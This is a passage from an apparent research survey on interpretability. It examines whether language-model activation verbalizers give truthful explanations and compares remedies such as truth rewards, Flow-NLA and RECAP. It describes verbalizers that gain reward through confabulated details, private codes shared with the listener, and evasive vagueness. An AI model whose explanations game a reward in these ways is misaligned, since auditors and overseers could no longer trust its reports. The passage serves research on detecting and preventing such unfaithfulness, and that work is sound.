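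Changing the audience can't fix this, because a list for doctors and a simpler one for patients could both be accurate about the X-ray, suit their readers perfectly, and still omit the label. The listener also learns from the explainer, so the choice of claims could come to signal the prediction, like the choice of pixel in L2X. In a user study, the explanations helped people match the classifier's predictions. This suggests that their usefulness doesn't depend entirely on such a code, but it doesn't show whether the claims gave the classifier's reasons.

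### What the reader has to predict

A prediction test can expose a false explanation only if the explanation leads the reader to a wrong prediction on some case in the test. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else, but its explanation is that it rejects renters. If 95% of applicants from that postcode rent and 95% of other applicants own their homes, a reader who believes the explanation will predict 95% of real decisions correctly. They will be wrong about every homeowner in the postcode and every renter outside it.

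*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its altered questions from real records because artificial changes can produce medically impossible patients. But some features usually occur together in real records, so an explanation that names the wrong one may score almost as well as one that names the right one. Tests of this kind should deliberately include applicants like the homeowner in the postcode, even if they are rare.

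Forward simulation is therefore a weak test of truth, especially when the reader was trained with the explainer. Detection scoring with random examples mainly tests whether a description names the right subject. Predictions about altered inputs can test which features a model relies on, but only if the reader is independent of the explainer, predicts less well without the explanation, and is tested on cases where the stated reason and its likely alternatives lead to different answers.

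An explanation could let a reader predict all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, two lenders' models could reject exactly the same applicants, one by adding up points and the other by comparing each applicant with past customers. To test a claim about an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model responds as the claim implies.

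Huang and colleagues tested the neuron descriptions this way. If a neuron represents years, then replacing its value in "The year after 2023 is" with the value it takes for a different year should change the model's answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied, even though these were among GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions. Part of the problem may be the choice of single neurons, since a model can spread a concept over many.

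## What keeps a listener-trained explainer truthful?

Tests can expose an explainer's false claims, but preventing them requires changing its training. Researchers have tried changing the reward, what the listener must reconstruct, the model under study, and the listener itself. The right change depends on whether the false claims help the listener or just don't lower the explainer's reward.

### Rewarding claims that check out

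The most direct remedy is to pay for truth. Bazzani and Mossing took three autoencoders that had finished 500 steps of training and gave them 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of explanations, then scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. With $s$ as that score, the verbalizer's reward became

$$-\|h-\hat h\|^2+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}.$$

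Bazzani and Mossing set $\beta$ so that the second term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. It does the same job as the weight on truth in the model of the two orange birds.

The share of checkable claims that were correct rose substantially. Most other scores hardly moved, but the explanations became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activation. This may be a side effect of the reward, because an added concept doesn't appear in the text and a verbalizer trained to stick to the text would tend to leave it out. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text for supervision because it would bias explanations away from what can be read from the activation alone.

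The judge's instructions also neither rewarded nor penalized claims that the text can't settle, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward therefore makes explanations more accurate about what the model was reading, which an auditor could look up anyway. It doesn't directly improve the accuracy of claims such as that the model suspects a test.

### How a penalty for falsehood leads to vagueness

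Bazzani and Mossing had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. This reduced the number of false claims, but mainly by making the explanations vague and hedged. For the text about Cornell gift cards, the verbalizer trained this way no longer named the wrong universities, but wrote of a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name costs $k$ points, and a safe phrase such as "a university" earns 0.1. A verbalizer that has probability $p$ of getting the name right does better by naming it only if

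$$p-k(1-p)>0.1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{0.1+k}{1+k}.$$

If wrong names carry no penalty, guessing a name is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. A 1-point penalty raises that threshold to 55%, and a 4-point penalty raises it to 82%. A verbalizer that can rarely work out the name will soon learn to output "a university" instead.

A verbalizer should sometimes be vague. If the activation contains no trace of Cornell, "a university" is the most specific description the verbalizer can give without guessing. Vagueness is a failure only when the activation contains the name and the verbalizer has stopped extracting it. The examples don't show whether the activations contained the name.

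The final phase mostly avoided the problem because the judge was instructed to give almost no credit to statements that were true but empty, and 50 steps left little time for the style to change. Claude's rating of the explanations' vagueness still rose from 3.2 to 3.6, so a longer phase might have led to the same problem.

Developers who add a truth reward late must also decide how long to train on reconstruction alone first. Longer training of this kind lowered some auditing scores, such as the one for dating a text, and didn't improve others. One test that showed no improvement asked a judge to tell from the explanation whether a misleading mark beside an option had caused the model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activation holds little information about this. Meanwhile, the verbalizer kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to conceal.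 The best stopping point therefore depends on the purpose, and one chosen for reconstruction quality may be a poor choice for auditing.

### Swapping false names for true ones

Another check takes less compute because it doesn't need a judge. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes rewarding an explanation for the share of its names and numbers that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps with Qwen 3.6-27B, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE, the measure of reconstruction quality, went from 0.413 to 0.419.

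Before this training, the text didn't support about 90% of the explanations' specific details. Yet replacing all of an explanation's names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting its topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The details may matter together even if few matter individually, which would reconcile this result with *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where most changes to claims made no difference. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, whereas the post changed every specific at once.

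The false details therefore helped the reconstructor more than other false details would have, but no more than true ones would, since the share of matching details more than tripled without making reconstruction worse. If this holds for other models, the problem with the ordinary reward is that it does too little to push the verbalizer toward the truth, not that it favours these falsehoods.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one model, and no comparison run continued for 800 steps under the old reward. The new reward is also based on the share of matching names, which a verbalizer can raise by naming fewer things or by attaching a real name to a false statement. Language-model judges preferred the new explanations 84% of the time, which is a better sign.

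### Rewarding answers as well as names

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, combined a check on names with a reward for listener success. Their verbalizer tries to write out a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. It first learns by imitating the real texts, and then learns from preferences:

1. The verbalizer writes eight candidate texts for each activation.
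2. A separate language model, which stays frozen, reads each candidate and answers one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail. A judge checks the answers against the source.
3. A program compares the names and numbers in the candidate with those in the source. Its score falls both for invented items and for missing ones.
4. Training makes a high-scoring candidate more likely relative to a low-scoring one.

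The combined score is $0.35G+0.35D+0.3A$, where $G$ and $D$ are the scores for the two answers and $A$ is the score for names and numbers. Each score runs from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues also tried the parts separately, using a small Qwen model.

| Reward | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist answers | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
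| Detail answers | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding the verbalizer only for the listener's answers improved those answers but made the names and numbers worse. This is a small but direct example of listener success diverging from literal accuracy, although we can't tell from the names score whether the verbalizer invented more names or omitted more. Including names in the reward recovered most of the loss but reduced the gain in gist.

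Over four rounds of training with Llama 3.1 8B, the average of the two answer scores rose from 0.458 to 0.608. The best rival method reached 0.492, though the comparison didn't include a natural language autoencoder. But the writing got worse. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, and the average length grew from 27 to 49 words.

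Zhao and colleagues then tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. It invented a patient's name 10% of the time, while three methods that answer questions directly from the activation did so 87% to 99% of the time. But the rate was 6% before the preference training, so that training can't explain why it is low. A more likely reason is that the method first writes a text, and another model then answers from it. If the text contains no name, the second model can answer without giving one. The method found the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly left names out.

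Preference training also made the explainer lose facts that the reward gave it no incentive to keep. Its accuracy on patients' sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as the answering model achieved with no information. Its accuracy on age, to within two years, fell from 49% to 27%.

### Rebuilding a range of activations

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task and left truth out of the reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, addresses the flaw they proved in ordinary reconstruction, which gives no reward to an explanation that correctly narrows four compass directions to east or west.

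In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a blurred copy of the activation,

$$x=a\,h+b\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and its task is to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is east, at $(1,0)$, and the blurred copy, after dividing by $a$, is at $(0.55,\,0.5)$. With the noise level that Lek and colleagues use in their illustration, the four possibilities now have these probabilities:

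| | East | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 51% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| With "it lies on the east–west line" | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Without the explanation, the best estimate is a compromise between east and north, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation now helps, reducing the error to about 0.01, because it rules out a direction that the blurred copy had left open.

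A single noise level wouldn't be enough. If the copy is nearly clean, the reconstructor doesn't need the explanation, and if it is nearly all noise, the task is the old one again. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a range of levels:

$$R=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2\,d\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2},$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. In the example, the explanation is worth about $\log 2$, or one bit, which is the right amount for halving the possibilities.

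Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models. The first pair of columns shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support. The second pair shows a judge's accuracy in classifying the texts using only the explanations.

| Model | Bad claims: ordinary | Bad claims: Flow-NLA | Classification: ordinary | Classification: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
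| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Writing defects also fell by a third to a half. The explanations remained about as useful, although for two of the models they became slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer or refuse. Most claims were still bad. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the decline that ordinary training causes, keeping the share of bad claims near or below its starting level.

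It isn't obvious why this should work. The new reward is given for information, and false words can carry information, as they do in a private code. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. One possible reason it works is that true but partial statements, which previously received no reward, now compete with invented details for the limited space.

A second change may also have helped keep the explanations truthful. They scored explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's past versions, so the listener adapted more slowly to the verbalizer's habits. Nobody has tested the two changes separately.

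### Changing the model under study

None of these rewards can make a verbalizer report a fact that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto concluded that this missing information is the main problem with specific details, and that the target model itself has to change. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction had raised its score, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences.

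Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds a set of simple predictors to the target model during training. Each one reads the activation at a chosen layer and has to predict some chosen content, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. The target model then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}},$$

where the first term is its usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' loss, and $w$ sets how much the second matters. To lower the second term, the model has to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear formula can read. Dingeto measured success with new linear formulas, called probes, in case the model and its original predictors had adapted to each other.

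In the miniature stories, the probes read the chosen content perfectly in all five runs, and the model's ordinary loss rose by only 0.001. Newly trained verbalizers then stated that content correctly almost every time. They still made false claims about events the model hadn't read yet, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those claims, and the private codes disappeared.

The result only partly carried over to Pythia-160M, the small model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by 0.010, which is too little to distinguish from zero. With 512, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, so the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 13% to 18% on average. The first attempt at 512 words failed because most of the words are absent from any given text. The predictors did well by always predicting "absent", and the new probes could read nothing. Dingeto had to rebalance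 the loss to give more weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

With 64 words, 44% to 46% of the words a new verbalizer reported were in the recent text, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. A probe reading the same activation was right about 80% of the time when it found as many of the words that were present. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between the verbalizer and the probe. The reconstruction still relied on many false words.

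The probes are therefore more reliable than the verbalizer, and Dingeto proposes using them to check it. On Pythia-160M, a probe caught 93% of the verbalizer's false claims about the chosen words, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. But someone has to choose the content in advance, and other content became no easier to read. Auditors use free-form explanations partly to find things nobody thought to list. "Suspects a test" would also be hard to list, because the predictors must be trained on correct answers.

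RECAP requires developers to train the target model itself, and the content becomes unreadable again within a few hundred steps of further training unless they keep the predictors running. Content that a probe can read may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. Altering the activation at the chosen layer barely changed what Pythia did.

### Changing the game

Denamganaï proposes adding a training term that rewards an explanation when the listener ranks a true account of the activation above a nearly identical false one. Nobody has tried this with natural language autoencoders. The closest test is the phrase-critic for bird captions, which learned from similarly altered sentences.

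The proposal needs explanations known to be true. Denamganaï suggests starting from the released autoencoders, but so few of the Qwen version's claims are true that training it to prefer its own explanations over edited copies would mostly teach it to prefer one false claim to another. Developers would have to check the claims first, which would give them most of what they need for a factuality reward. Training against false edited copies would still help, because it would force the reconstructor to notice one-word changes.

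Replacing the listener is a remedy for private codes. Captioning researchers have trained with fixed listeners for years, and Jethani and colleagues' selector stopped encoding answers in its choice of pixels once its predictor was trained on randomly chosen pixels. With autoencoders, researchers have mostly used an independent listener as a check. Lek and colleagues found that a frozen reconstructor scored 0.332 with Flow-NLA's initial explanations and 0.466 with those produced after 200 training steps, so the verbalizer's progress didn't depend on its partner learning new conventions.

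Denamganaï also describes an experiment in which Audrey Anurin gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. The second reconstructor could still use them, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss could come from conventions shared only by the first model's explainer and reconstructor, and some from differences between the two models' activations.

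Using an independent listener wouldn't remove false claims that any reader would find useful, such as calling another Joseon king "Sejong", or false claims that make no difference to anyone.

The standard recipe already includes the third change, a penalty for departing from human-like text, yet unsupported claims still increased in Lek and colleagues' ordinary runs. At best, the penalty preserves the verbalizer's initial truthfulness, and the verbalizer had almost none after the false warm start in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

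### Teaching from measured causes

Developers could also drop the listener and show the model examples of good explanations. The difficulty is finding out what the right explanation is. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did so by experiment. For each input $x$ that a model had classified as $\hat y$, they blanked out one word $w$ at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell:

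$$I(w)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w}).$$

They then trained the model to name the word that most affected its answer. If the model labels "I hate waking up early" negative and "hate" had the largest effect on that label, the correct explanation is "hate".

To test the result, Doi and colleagues removed the word the model named and measured the share of cases in which its answer changed. On tweets, training on explanations raised this share from 12% to 30% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 14% to 26% for one with 13 billion. Training on correct classifications instead made almost no difference. Other kinds of explanation also improved, such as rewriting the sentence so that the model would change its answer. A few combinations of task and model got worse.

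The scores are low partly because the examples were imperfect. Removing the single most influential word changed the smaller model's answer in only 34% of cases, since many decisions don't depend on one word. Both models are also old. But this training, like Hase and Potts's use of altered questions, ties explanations to the model's behavior and not just to its input. Applying it to activations would require researchers to create known internal states and reward the verbalizer for reporting them.

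### The remedies compared

Researchers have tested these remedies on different models with different judges, so the figures below don't show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rewards true claims in a short final phase | False claims about the text | Substantially more accurate on one 8B model | Slightly vaguer; less likely to report added concepts |
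| Judge penalises false claims throughout | False claims about the text | Fewer false claims | Vague, hedged explanations |
| Reward for matching names and numbers | Invented specifics | Matches rose from 12% to 42% on one model | Ignores what the explanation says about them |
| Preferences for good answers and matching names | Missing or wrong content | Answer scores rose from 0.46 to 0.61 | Repetition; lost details about age and sex |
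| Flow-NLA | Partial information that earns no reward | Bad claims 9 to 17 points lower on three models | Most claims still bad; cause uncertain |
| RECAP | Facts missing from the activation; private codes | Near-perfect in miniature; true words rose from 6% to about 45% on Pythia | Covers only chosen content; changes the target model |
| False rivals | Nearly identical false accounts | Proposed for autoencoders; a related critic helped bird captions | Needs accounts known to be true |
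| Fixed or independent listener | Private codes | Tested in captioning and feature selection; mainly a check for autoencoders | Leaves falsehoods that help or don't affect every reader |
| Penalty for leaving the starting style | Unreadable text | Standard practice, but unsupported claims still increased | Preserves falsehoods present at the start |
| Training on measured causes | Wrong reasons for a decision | Score rose from 12% to 30% on one task | Tested on old models, mainly with one-word reasons |
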